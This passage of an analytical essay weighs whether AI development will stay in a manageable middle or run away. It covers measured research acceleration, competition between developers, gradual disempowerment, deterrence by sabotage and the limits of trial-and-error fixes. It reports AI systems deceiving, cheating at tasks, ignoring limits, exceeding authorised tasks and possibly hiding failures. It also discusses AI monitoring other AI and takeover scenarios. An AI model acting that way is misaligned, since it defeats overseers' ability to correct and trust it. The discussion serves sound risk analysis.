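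Suppose AI took over all AI research when the pace of progress had already doubled, so that the first doubling of software took three months instead of six. At *r* = 0.7, the next three doublings would take 4.0, 5.4 and 7.3 months, and the speedup would be gone after about a year. At *r* = 1.2, they would take 2.7, 2.4 and 2.1 months. The initial pace would be the same in both cases, so measuring it would not distinguish them.

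Anthropic isn't at the starting point of this example, because people still do or direct the most important research there, so the effort in the equation doesn't yet rise in proportion to the quality of the software. The current figures could be misleadingly low, since the pace might jump once AI can do the remaining human work. It's also possible that the current gains come from the work that is easiest to automate, and that the rest will take much longer.

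Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why even a doubled pace requires a remarkable amount of help from AI. She works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Overall progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If only the software part speeds up, it has to run perhaps two to three times as fast for the total to double.
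2. Software progress depends on both labour and experiments. If they matter equally and the computing power for experiments doesn't grow faster, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, which is four to nine times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI has to add more and more labour just to hold the new pace. After several months, the necessary speed-up may be about ten times.

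Cotra compares a tenfold speed-up to giving every researcher ten days to work for each day that passes outside the company. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because large teams duplicate work and have to coordinate.

Her third step is the main reason a doubled pace might fade. If AI's contribution to labour stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old rate. Her first two steps imply that quadrupling the overall pace would take a labour speed-up of roughly 30 to 50 times if software supplied between half and two-thirds of past progress, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find.

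But AI labour has been growing quickly, and Cotra considers it a reasonable default that researchers will get faster and faster as the models improve. She says that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation of METR's finding implies superintelligence within a year, but that her estimate of the labour speed-up is very uncertain.

Direct evidence for a tenfold speed-up is mixed. Anthropic's employees informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which is close to Cotra's estimate. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* said that each engineer contributed eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but that this almost certainly overstated the real gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argued that if the code was as good and as concise as before, standard economic models would still imply that coding agents had made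 researchers more than twice as productive. Others at METR disagreed.

Self-reports are even weaker evidence. In METR's May survey (2026), people typically said that AI had tripled their speed but multiplied the value of their work by only 1.4 to 2, and METR saw reasons to suspect that even the lower figures were too high. In April, Redwood Research doubted in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that Anthropic had reached a fourfold speed-up of all its employees' work. If METR's later estimate and Cotra's arithmetic are both right, the speed-up either passed that level within months or was already higher than Redwood believed.

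AI's judgement may limit the next stage. On 20 November, METR published a second report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), based on tests of public models. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes continued exponential gains on tasks whose answers a computer can check. The models did worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

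Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can mark each attempt. Training a model to choose research directions is harder because a choice may take months to prove right or wrong. If good research depends heavily on such choices, faster coding will eventually leave researchers waiting for good ideas. The results fit Kapoor and Narayanan's general expectation, but they come from public models, and the models inside the laboratories are stronger.

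### Google DeepMind's two accounts

Google DeepMind's findings in October 2026 were very different from METR's. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company found no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. Its internal capabilities index had risen at a steady rate, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, but DeepMind attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

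Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more impressed in an interview published on 29 November. He called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The article uses the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists build its successors.

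Both accounts can be true. If ideas are getting harder to find, progress might have slowed without AI, so AI could be doing a large and growing share of the work while progress only keeps to its old trend. A company can also release models more often without improving them more each year. Kavukcuoglu may have been describing how his researchers work now, while the October report measured what their work had achieved.

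Something may also have changed in the intervening weeks, or an executive may have made the work sound more exciting than his own company's data supported. The October findings are better evidence about pace because they rest on a measured index, and the interview contains no competing measurement. But DeepMind produced those findings itself, and no outside evaluator has published a study of DeepMind equivalent to METR's.

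The contrast with Anthropic may be real, because Anthropic could have automated more of its research or found better uses for the same kind of help. It may also come partly from how progress was measured, since METR's figure for all developers' models is lower. One company moving twice as fast is enough to cause most of the dangers that Christiano describes. But if AI writes most of the code at two leading laboratories and has doubled progress at only one, then writing code is not enough by itself to start a runaway.

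### From METR's figure to a forecast

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, responded to METR's report within days. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) combined METR's estimate that the pace of progress had doubled with its guess that 80% of the acceleration came from AI. It concluded that, with AI's help, progress was about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been, which put the real world five months ahead of the group's fictional scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the group's most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of such a large effect by November.

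They then estimated when a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive, which they define as roughly the point when a company would rather work with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Most of their methods simply extend a recent trend.

| Method | Predicted date |
| --- | --- |
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste, with no further acceleration | July or September 2027 |
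| Extend employees' own reports of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's data on how far it has automated its research tasks | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing research benefit from each point on the capability index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulated futures that match the 1.7 figure | February 2027 |

Research taste is skill at choosing experiments worth running. The last method uses the group's full model, which simulates many futures under different assumptions about how AI affects research. The forecasters looked only at the simulations that matched METR's estimate. When they also required the simulations to match a smaller effect of 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later. All the forecasters now think a superhuman AI researcher will likely arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

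The agreement between the methods is less reassuring than it looks, because several of them use data from Anthropic over the same unusual year, and some of those data are employees' impressions. If the company's recent pace was a temporary burst, most of the methods would be wrong.

The first step also depends on which of METR's figures is used. Taking 80% of the acceleration in the main estimate gives a speed-up of about 1.7 times, while the same calculation with the figure for all developers gives about 1.3. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. The lower result is close to the top of that range, so it would not have much surprised a forecaster who shared Greenblatt's expectation and trusted the figure for all developers.

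The filtering is the weakest step, though. When a model gives an event less than a 4% chance and the event seems to happen, the model may be wrong about how AI research works. Filtering keeps the model and selects the rare simulations in which its other assumptions happened to produce the right number. Lifland and colleagues looked for an explanation of their earlier error but reached no strong conclusion. They also warned that they had published quickly and might have made mistakes, but thought these were very unlikely to change the main result.

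In the typical selected simulation, AI already had the research taste of a median human researcher in September 2026. That is hard to reconcile with the finding in METR's second report that none of the evaluations designed by public models was useful. Internal models may well be better, and designing evaluations is only one kind of research. But if AI's judgement is weaker than in the filtered model, February 2027 is much too early, and the other methods that rely on research taste are less reliable too.

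Lifland and colleagues may still be right that AI will automate AI research soon. Their simplest extrapolation also reaches the goal in 2027, without any further acceleration. But it requires AI's taste to improve smoothly from its present level to well beyond that of the best humans, at a rate that forecasters inferred mostly from tasks with clear answers.

### A series of changes instead of one leap

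"From AGI to ASI", written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, considers what might happen after AI matches people at most cognitive work. Genewein and colleagues take a runaway seriously but treat it as one of several possibilities. AI could also advance through larger models, new technical approaches, or large groups of AI agents working together.

The researchers start with effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software running on it. Each year, computing power per dollar has grown about 1.5-fold, investment about 2.5-fold, and algorithmic efficiency about threefold. Multiplied together, these give slightly more than 11-fold growth a year, which the researchers round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would increase a thousandfold in three years without any new acceleration from AI research.

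If each equal step in ability takes ten times as much effective compute, exponential growth in effective compute produces only linear progress. If ability instead rises in proportion to effective compute, it grows exponentially too. Recursive self-improvement could make growth faster than exponential, but Genewein and colleagues call it a strong assumption that such growth would be sustained. In finite systems, frictions usually reduce the growth rate long before it approaches infinity, and the curve bends into an S shape, though nobody knows where it would bend for AI research.

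They therefore suggest that AI may produce breakthroughs in one field after another, so that people experience a series of major changes instead of a single transformation when AI reaches human level. This is easier to reconcile with muddling through, because institutions would have a chance to learn from one change before the next. But the changes would still be disruptive, though less so than a runaway. Even if the most advanced models stopped improving, the cost of running today's best AI could fall about fourfold a year. A task that cost $1 billion in computing power would then cost about $250,000 after six years, so many people could afford work that only the richest laboratories can do now.

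### What 2027 could show

The most useful next step would be to repeat the measurement at Anthropic. If the pace rose from twice the old rate to three or four times, without faster growth in computing power, that would favour a runaway. If it stayed near twice the old rate, or fell back towards the old rate while AI did more and more of the work, that would favour the smoother view. A few months of data won't be enough to tell, because the curves begin so close together, especially as models are already reaching the top of many benchmarks.

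Results from other laboratories would show whether Anthropic is an exception. If an outside evaluation found a similar speed-up at DeepMind, Anthropic's would be much less likely to be a temporary burst or a quirk of one company's index. If DeepMind automated much more of its research and its pace still stayed on trend, people who expect a runaway would have to explain why.

Early signs of whether AI research can run away will be easiest to find in AI's research judgement. METR could repeat its test and see whether its staff want to use any of the evaluations that AI designs. Laboratories could report whether AI had chosen and completed an important improvement to model training without human direction. If AI succeeded at both, the best current reason to expect a slowdown would be gone. If it kept failing through 2027 despite getting much better at coding and mathematics, that would suggest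 that human researchers still limit how fast AI can improve AI, and that performance on checkable tasks is a poor guide to when AI can replace them.

The AI Futures Project has made predictions specific enough to be proved wrong. The filtered model's median date for a superhuman AI researcher is February. If February passes without one, that will count somewhat against the model, but only somewhat, because a median leaves half the probability for later dates. If 2027 ends without one, most of the group's other methods will have failed too. All the forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, so they can be tested this way only if nobody does.

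Revenue is a less direct signal, but companies can't easily keep it secret. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Much of the faster growth came from Anthropic, which was growing about tenfold a year, becoming a larger part of the total. A better test is whether Anthropic can keep growing tenfold a year now that it is much bigger. Even that could reflect faster adoption of existing models, so it would be evidence of a runaway only if the models themselves were also improving faster.

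## Whether competition among developers makes the middle more or less stable

A middle outcome could fail even without runaway AI research, because companies and states might give up control to stay ahead of one another. The fourth premise of the middle case is that customers, courts and regulators can restrain this pressure. Some people go further and see competition as protection, since no developer can take over if several others are about as strong.

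### The case for several strong developers

When rivals have similar models, customers can switch between them, researchers can use one company's model to examine another's, and network defenders have much the same tools as attackers. Boaz Barak makes much of this argument in *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026). Barak, who drew up the Five Worlds with Aaronson, has posts at OpenAI and Harvard but wrote the essay in his own name. He sorts safety measures into those that increase control, such as limiting access to the strongest models, and those that increase distribution, such as giving more people good models. He thinks neither extreme would work but is especially wary of reducing competition among providers or reserving advanced AI for a chosen few.

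Barak fears concentrated power, as in AI-Dystopia, where a government no longer needs people who could refuse its orders. He would rather give courts, legislators, journalists and citizens strong AI of their own than build AI dissidents, because he wouldn't trust a model to decide when to leak state secrets. An AI monitor can read every document in a large archive, and its operators can erase its memory afterwards, so a government could show it material that no human watchdog would see.

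Barak also thinks that AI systems can check one another. He describes current failures as "bounded misalignment", meaning that a model may cheat at a task or ignore limits to finish it, but doesn't secretly pursue an unrelated goal. If so, two models with different instructions won't conspire, and one can monitor the other even if the monitored model is weaker. He accepts that this could change as models improve. A single company could use this method with its own models, so it isn't strictly an argument for competition. Having several developers helps mainly if one company's models share a flaw that another company's models don't have.

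Barak expects AI to help defenders more than attackers in computer security. If writing code costs almost nothing, companies no longer have to choose between fixing bugs and adding features, and a small hospital can have virtual security staff on duty day and night. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) disagree when it comes to the most important targets. Power grids and water systems may run unpatched software for decades, because operators can't shut the systems down or the supplier no longer exists. An engineered biological virus could spread long before anyone developed a treatment.

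They think frequently updated programs such as web browsers are easier to defend, but even browsers are vulnerable between the publication of a fix and its installation. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an October 2026 experiment in which GLM 5.3, a model that anyone can download, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases. The fixes were already public but hadn't yet reached users. Defenders who have the same model as the attacker therefore still need to get fixes onto every machine in time. Barak concedes that attackers may be quicker to adopt AI at first, and he is less sure about biological weapons.

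### How close the competitors are

The stabilising argument depends on followers staying near the leaders. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this gap for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. For each one, he counted the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

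Others have used different measures. Epoch AI uses its own capability index, while Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks, 8 of which have private questions.

| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
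| Raschka | Amazon Ergo, the best American one on that date | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | Average on its index since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | About 4.4 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The larger gap on private benchmarks suggests that public tests overstate the ability of open-weight models, perhaps because developers can tune a model to questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they did not release. So a hospital using the best downloadable model may be well over three months behind the strongest model inside an AI lab, though that is still a short lag by the standards of most industries.

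How much a short lead matters depends on the speed of progress. In Mozilla's data, the length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lead lets them handle tasks about 1.7 times as long as their rivals can. If the doubling time halved and the lead stayed the same, the ratio would be about 3. In a runaway, the ratio could grow much larger, and rivals that had kept the leader in check might no longer be able to. The stabilising argument therefore depends on steady progress and is weak in the world that Christiano fears.

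### Racing to the precipice

Close competition may also make developers less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes this argument with a simple mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team's ability is a random number between 0 and *μ*, and each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its ability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

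A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't care which team succeeds, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are five teams, *μ* is 2, enmity is 1, and no team knows how able any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety, *s*, by one percentage point raises its chance of winning by half a point. Beating a rival is worth *s* to the team, so it gains 0.5 × *s* points. It also takes on one extra point of risk whenever it wins, which happens one time in five, so it loses 0.2 points on average. The gain and loss balance when *s* is 0.4. All five teams settle at that level, and the chance of disaster is 60%.

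With only two teams, each wins half the time, so the same cut in safety loses a team 0.5 points. The benefit of the cut can't exceed that, so both teams stay completely safe. Adding rivals is dangerous because a team that expects to lose has less reason to worry about what its own AI would do if it won. The general formula here is *s* = *μ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

Armstrong and colleagues solved two more cases, one in which each team knows its own ability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. With *μ* still at 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

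| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's ability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

When every team knows the others' abilities, the strongest team's safety level is its lead divided by *e*, so a team with a small lead takes large risks. This is awkward for people who want developers to stay close together, because a close race stops one company from dominating but also leaves the leader little room for caution. Today's companies are nearer to this case than to ignorance, because public rankings show roughly where each one stands, though not what it has in private.

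But more rivals and more information don't always raise the risk. If *μ* is 5, enmity is 0.5 and teams know only their own ability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak teams gamble here, and a weak team is less likely to win against a larger field. If *μ* is 1 and two teams have enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% when each knows only its own ability but 42% when both know everything.

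The percentages follow from strong assumptions, so they aren't forecasts. In the model, one team wins everything, only that team's precautions matter, and every precaution slows a team down. The teams choose once, without learning from accidents, signing agreements or answering to customers and regulators. The winner-takes-all assumption matters most. If the company in second place can also build a profitable business, it has much less reason to take risks to finish first. Narayanan and Kapoor would add that customers avoid unreliable products, so some kinds of safety help a company win.

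The stabilising argument therefore fits best when progress is steady and several companies can prosper, since competition may then limit each company's power without causing reckless haste. Companies are much closer to the race model if they believe that the first to automate AI research will leave the rest behind, and that belief may matter as much as whether it is true.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust, sharing technology and merging projects, because each reduces enmity or the number of teams. Barak would resist merging, however. A single careful project might be the safest way to build a dangerous machine, but it might also be the easiest way for a few people to take power.

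### Losing influence without losing a race

Competition could end human control even if no developer won a race and no AI system disobeyed. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that institutions serve people for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and institutions need people's work and cooperation. This need gives even dictators some reason to keep their subjects alive and productive. It is easy to underestimate how much the need protects people because nobody has ever lived in a society without it. AI that worked better and more cheaply than people would remove that need.

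Firms make what people want largely because people have money, which most of them earn by working. Labour's share of American output has stayed near 60% for over a century. As AI improves, a firm that keeps people closely involved in its decisions may lose to one that doesn't. If employers and students expect AI to take over a skill soon, they may stop investing in it, and AI then gets the work sooner. Wages might rise for a while as people concentrate on the remaining tasks, then collapse before automation is complete.

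States have educated citizens and given them rights partly because they needed taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues compare a future AI-powered state with countries that depend on oil revenue, whose rulers have less need to listen to their citizens. A government that taxed AI companies and used AI for policing would need its citizens' cooperation even less, and could stop a protest before it became a threat.

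Culture has depended on people too. Harmful ideas have always spread, but an idea that destroyed the communities holding it tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, recommend and discuss ideas could keep such an idea going without healthy human communities. They could also test millions of messages to find the ones people can't resist, leaving societies less time to become wary of them, as they slowly did with spam.

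Kulveit and colleagues think that when one institution tries to correct another, as people usually expect, it could make things worse. If wages vanish, the state can pay everyone an income, but this moves the weakness from the economy to the state, because citizens then rely on a government that no longer depends on them. If the state protects people from manipulative AI content, it gains more power over what voters believe. Companies that have grown rich by replacing workers can pay for lobbying and advertising that make further replacement acceptable.

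Raemon's argument about selection starts after AI systems have come to dominate, and this account explains how that could happen without a takeover. It also means that aligning each AI system with its user's wishes isn't enough to prevent this, because competition could lead every manager to let their system decide more, even if it's perfectly obedient.

### Whether people would go along with it

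In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that people in such scenarios hardly react. He points out that Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that worsens the loss of influence, but none that slows it. New machines have often provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to get rules on AI. Many of the workers now at risk are skilled professionals, who may organise better than the loom-breakers did.

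Jedlička also doubts that the loss would be uniform. The European Union protects workers more strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party tightly controls both companies and public debate, so these places may adopt AI at different speeds and for different purposes. He calls one possible result a "social singularity", in which people react so strongly to the expected arrival of superhuman AI that they change or prevent it.

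Kulveit and colleagues' remarks about AI policing partly answer Jedlička's objection, since resistance works only while rulers have reason to fear it. Jedlička himself says that the direct effects of machine-breaking were often short-lived and that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He gives no probability that resistance would succeed. His objection makes a smooth, worldwide decline less likely, but some of the alternatives he describes are violent conflicts that could also end the middle.

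Barak has a more hopeful reply for democracies. He thinks voters wouldn't put up with a permanent underclass, because dislike of AI already unites Americans from both parties, and any government would have to respond to widespread economic pain. This is persuasive for the next few elections, but less so for a time when voters have lost their economic importance, which is what worries Kulveit and colleagues. Barak shares their concern that AI could weaken democracy itself.

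Slow adoption gives people more time to resist, since AI can't make workers and soldiers unnecessary while most firms barely use it. But people may also spend that time getting used to leaving decisions to AI.

### A failure of the middle or a form of it

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative disempowerment, in which people may grow richer while their share of influence shrinks, from absolute disempowerment, in which AI activity outbids them for land and energy until they struggle to meet basic needs. Absolute disempowerment is clearly not a middle outcome, but relative disempowerment can begin as one. A country where AI does most office work is still in the middle if its parliament can restrict that AI and enforce the restriction.

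The same country leaves the middle once people can no longer do this, even if they are comfortable and hold regular elections. Hendrycks and colleagues describe how that could happen without anyone choosing it. People lose the skills they would need to take back the work, and switching off the AI becomes too disruptive because essential services depend on it. A useful test is therefore whether a government could withdraw an important AI system without wrecking the economy or its defences.

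The middle could end without anyone noticing at the time. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking how many major corporate decisions AI makes and how much money it spends without supervision. Without measures like these, two forecasters could look at the same prosperous society in 2045 and disagree about whether the middle had survived.

### Deterrence by sabotage

Competition between states may be more dangerous than competition between companies, because states are more hostile to each other and no court has authority over them. Hendrycks and colleagues fear that a government might accept a risk of 10 percent or more of losing control of AI rather than fall behind an enemy. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

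Hendrycks and colleagues expect deterrence to prevent a state from gambling on building superintelligence alone. A state that tried would threaten its rivals whether it succeeded or lost control, so the rivals would sabotage the project before it finished. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

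The sabotage could escalate in steps. Spies would first find out what a project was doing. Hackers or bribed insiders could then quietly spoil a training run, and if that failed, a state could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply. Missile strikes would come later, followed by threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hiding the machines underground would be a poor defence, since construction could take three to five times as long and a saboteur could interfere throughout.

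Hendrycks and colleagues want states to keep a small attack from starting a war by making these steps clear to one another and building large data centres far from cities. They also propose inspections to distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. AI inspectors might one day examine a rival's code and report only whether it broke the rules.

If this deterrence worked, it would weaken the main assumption of the race model, because the country in the lead would be attacked instead of rewarded. States would also need to know how close their rivals are, since they can't sabotage a project they haven't found. In the race model, however, that knowledge leads teams to take more risks.

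*Against racing to AGI* (2025) sees some promise in deterrence because it would slow both sides and avoid many of the harms of a race. But it warns that sabotage could lead to military escalation, and considers it implausible that deterrence would stop progress permanently. If developers learned to protect their projects from hackers and insiders, only the threat of missiles would be left, and the standoff would become dangerously unstable. This is in tension with Christiano's proposal to tighten security first, because better security also removes the gentler ways of stopping a company that won't slow down.

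Detection may be harder than the nuclear comparison suggests. Even METR, working inside Anthropic with the company's help, could give only a wide range for how much progress there had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to judge from outside whether a rival had crossed a line that neither side could define exactly. It might act too late, or bomb a data centre that was only serving customers.

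Barak describes how such a standoff could fail. In his scenario, the American government responds to a terrorist attack that uses AI by restricting new models to laboratories and national security. China begins a secret programme. Each side hears rumours about the other's progress, until one believes it has a temporary advantage and strikes first. Barak thinks a good outcome is more likely overall, but that if AI goes badly, the cause will probably be a "hot mess" of this kind, with many problems combining.

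Even supporters of deterrence don't expect it to preserve the middle indefinitely. Hendrycks and colleagues write that the standoff is not meant to last for decades. Deterrence also does nothing to prevent gradual disempowerment, and might encourage it, because their strategy calls for states to strengthen their armed forces with AI while deterring one another.

### Restraint in 2026

Two leading companies held back in 2026 while their rivals were close behind. In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported more deception and difficulty staying within authorised tasks.

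OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so it lost some weeks of sales through the decision but stayed among the leaders. The decision may also have been good business, because few customers want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions. The episode supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that the market rewards some kinds of control, but it is weaker evidence about dangers that customers wouldn't notice. Shelving a release also doesn't stop a company from using the model internally, which Barak considers one of the riskiest ways to use AI.

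Anthropic's decision went further because it affected training. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the reasons, which were to improve alignment and the protection of its model weights. No incident had forced the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. One commenter noted that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from improving capabilities to safety work.

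The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, welcomed the delay as a step in the right direction but thought it far too small. Most of the six weeks could be made up because Anthropic continued smaller-scale research, so the run that starts in January can use better methods than one that started in November, and because other companies didn't stop. The estimate depends on the group's model of AI progress, but even if it is several times too low, the delay would postpone those capabilities by weeks at most.

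These decisions count against the most pessimistic reading of the race model, in which close rivals abandon all caution. They fit its more moderate result, that a leader gives up part of its lead to improve safety. Anthropic had a lead to give up, since its Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first among public models in December by Raschka's figures. Neither company has yet accepted a delay that clearly let a competitor take first place, which would be much stronger evidence that developers can remain cautious under competition.

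In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei wrote that commercial incentives could turn AI development into a race to the bottom, and called for slower gains in capability. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed the call, that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed it more cautiously, and that the White House pushed back. Public agreement among rivals is a start, but agreeing is easy until one of them has to give something up.

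Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. He notes that Amodei, despite his worries, didn't delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public, which went ahead in November. He also objects to Amodei's comparison of METR's monitoring to bank supervision, because banks obey their supervisors only when the government can punish them, and METR can't punish anyone.

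Amodei's second essay partly answers this objection by proposing principles for legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists them as risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with access like an employee's, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier. A law that applied to every American developer would let each slow down without losing ground to the others. But Barak warns that if a pause covers new models but not sales, companies may compete even harder for customers before it ends. Inspectors might also struggle to enforce a pause, because developers could disguise training as ordinary use of a model.

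American law wouldn't bind Chinese developers. Amodei says American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and in Raschka's comparison of public models, the best Chinese open-weight model is only three months behind. If Chinese companies kept their pace, a purely American slowdown could delay the frontier by a few months to a year before China caught up. Amodei appears to believe that good choices at home can make the risk very small. Lifland thinks that would take many years of slower development, and therefore probably an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show that the United States was serious, then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would resume development as slowly as the United States could without losing.

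## Whether repeated partial fixes can keep up with more capable AI

Slower development helps only if developers use the extra time to repair their systems and the repairs still work on the stronger systems that follow. The fifth premise of the middle case is that the repairs will still work, because failures will show up while they are small enough for ordinary engineering to handle. Most repairs to AI are partial fixes that leave the general cause in place, but that alone is not an objection, since Lindblom's small steps were imperfect too.

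### What trial and error needs

Trial and error works only if somebody notices the failure and enough people survive to respond. Before more capable systems arrive, investigators then have to work out why the failure happened and find a fix that will also work on them.

Aviation meets these conditions unusually well. In 1954, two Comets, the first jet airliners, broke up over the Mediterranean three months apart. Nobody could overlook the crashes, and the deaths were limited to the people on board. British investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate repeated flights until the cabin burst. The cause was metal fatigue, which affects every aeroplane, so other manufacturers could use the finding. The Comets stayed on the ground while engineers designed a stronger version.

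Even in aviation, fixes can come too late to save some people. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed five months apart in 2018 and 2019 because of the same control software, and regulators grounded the plane only after the second crash, which killed 157 people. But the industry survived the delay and could still learn from it.

With AI, all these conditions are in doubt. A system might hide its failures, or fail so badly that nobody is left to correct it. Developers understand their models far less than engineers understand metal, and a new model may arrive within months. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) describe a "capability-control gap" between what AI systems can do and the combined ability of developers and governments to understand, monitor and interrupt them. They point out that a widening gap can be harmless if safeguards have enough margin, and that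 a steady gap may already be unsafe. The gap is a way of organising questions and can't be measured, because nobody has a common unit for capability and control.

Imperfect repairs can preserve a middle outcome for a very long time, but only if they reduce the risk faster than new capabilities add to it. If each new generation of AI had a 5% chance of causing an irreversible failure, the chance of getting through ten generations without one would be about 60%, and it would keep falling after that. If the lessons from each generation halved the risk in the next, the chance of avoiding such a failure would stay near 90%, however many generations followed.

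### The argument that there is no second try

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that trial and error will fail when the stakes are highest. They divide the future into Before, when AI can neither kill everyone nor resist attempts to change its goals, and After, when it could do so if it tried. In their view, developers need methods that work After but can test them only Before.

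A commenter on *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* quotes an online supplement to the book that compares this to choosing a dictator. Suppose you might give your co-worker Bob control of the country, and you first make him mock dictator of a town. The townspeople can still beat him up and refuse him the real job, so his good behaviour shows little about what he would do with an army.

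Developers could try to make an AI believe it has a real chance to take over, then watch what it does. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that developers would need a good theory of how the AI thinks to know whether the deception reproduces the real situation, and that they could not test that theory in the real situation either. If the AI designs smarter successors, developers also need a theory of how minds change from one generation to the next.

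In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that failure on the first really dangerous try would be fatal. Later, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, he answers people who expect to patch problems as they arise with the example of the Viking 1 lander, which was built to accept software updates by radio from Earth. In 1982, after six years on Mars, the lander received an update meant to protect its battery, but the update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed its antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so engineers could not fix the error.

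His other space example is NASA's Mars Observer probe. NASA lost contact with it three days before it was due to enter orbit, probably because fuel vapours had leaked and collected in its pipes during 11 months of weightlessness. Engineers knew the relevant physics and chemistry very well, but no test on Earth could have reproduced those months exactly.

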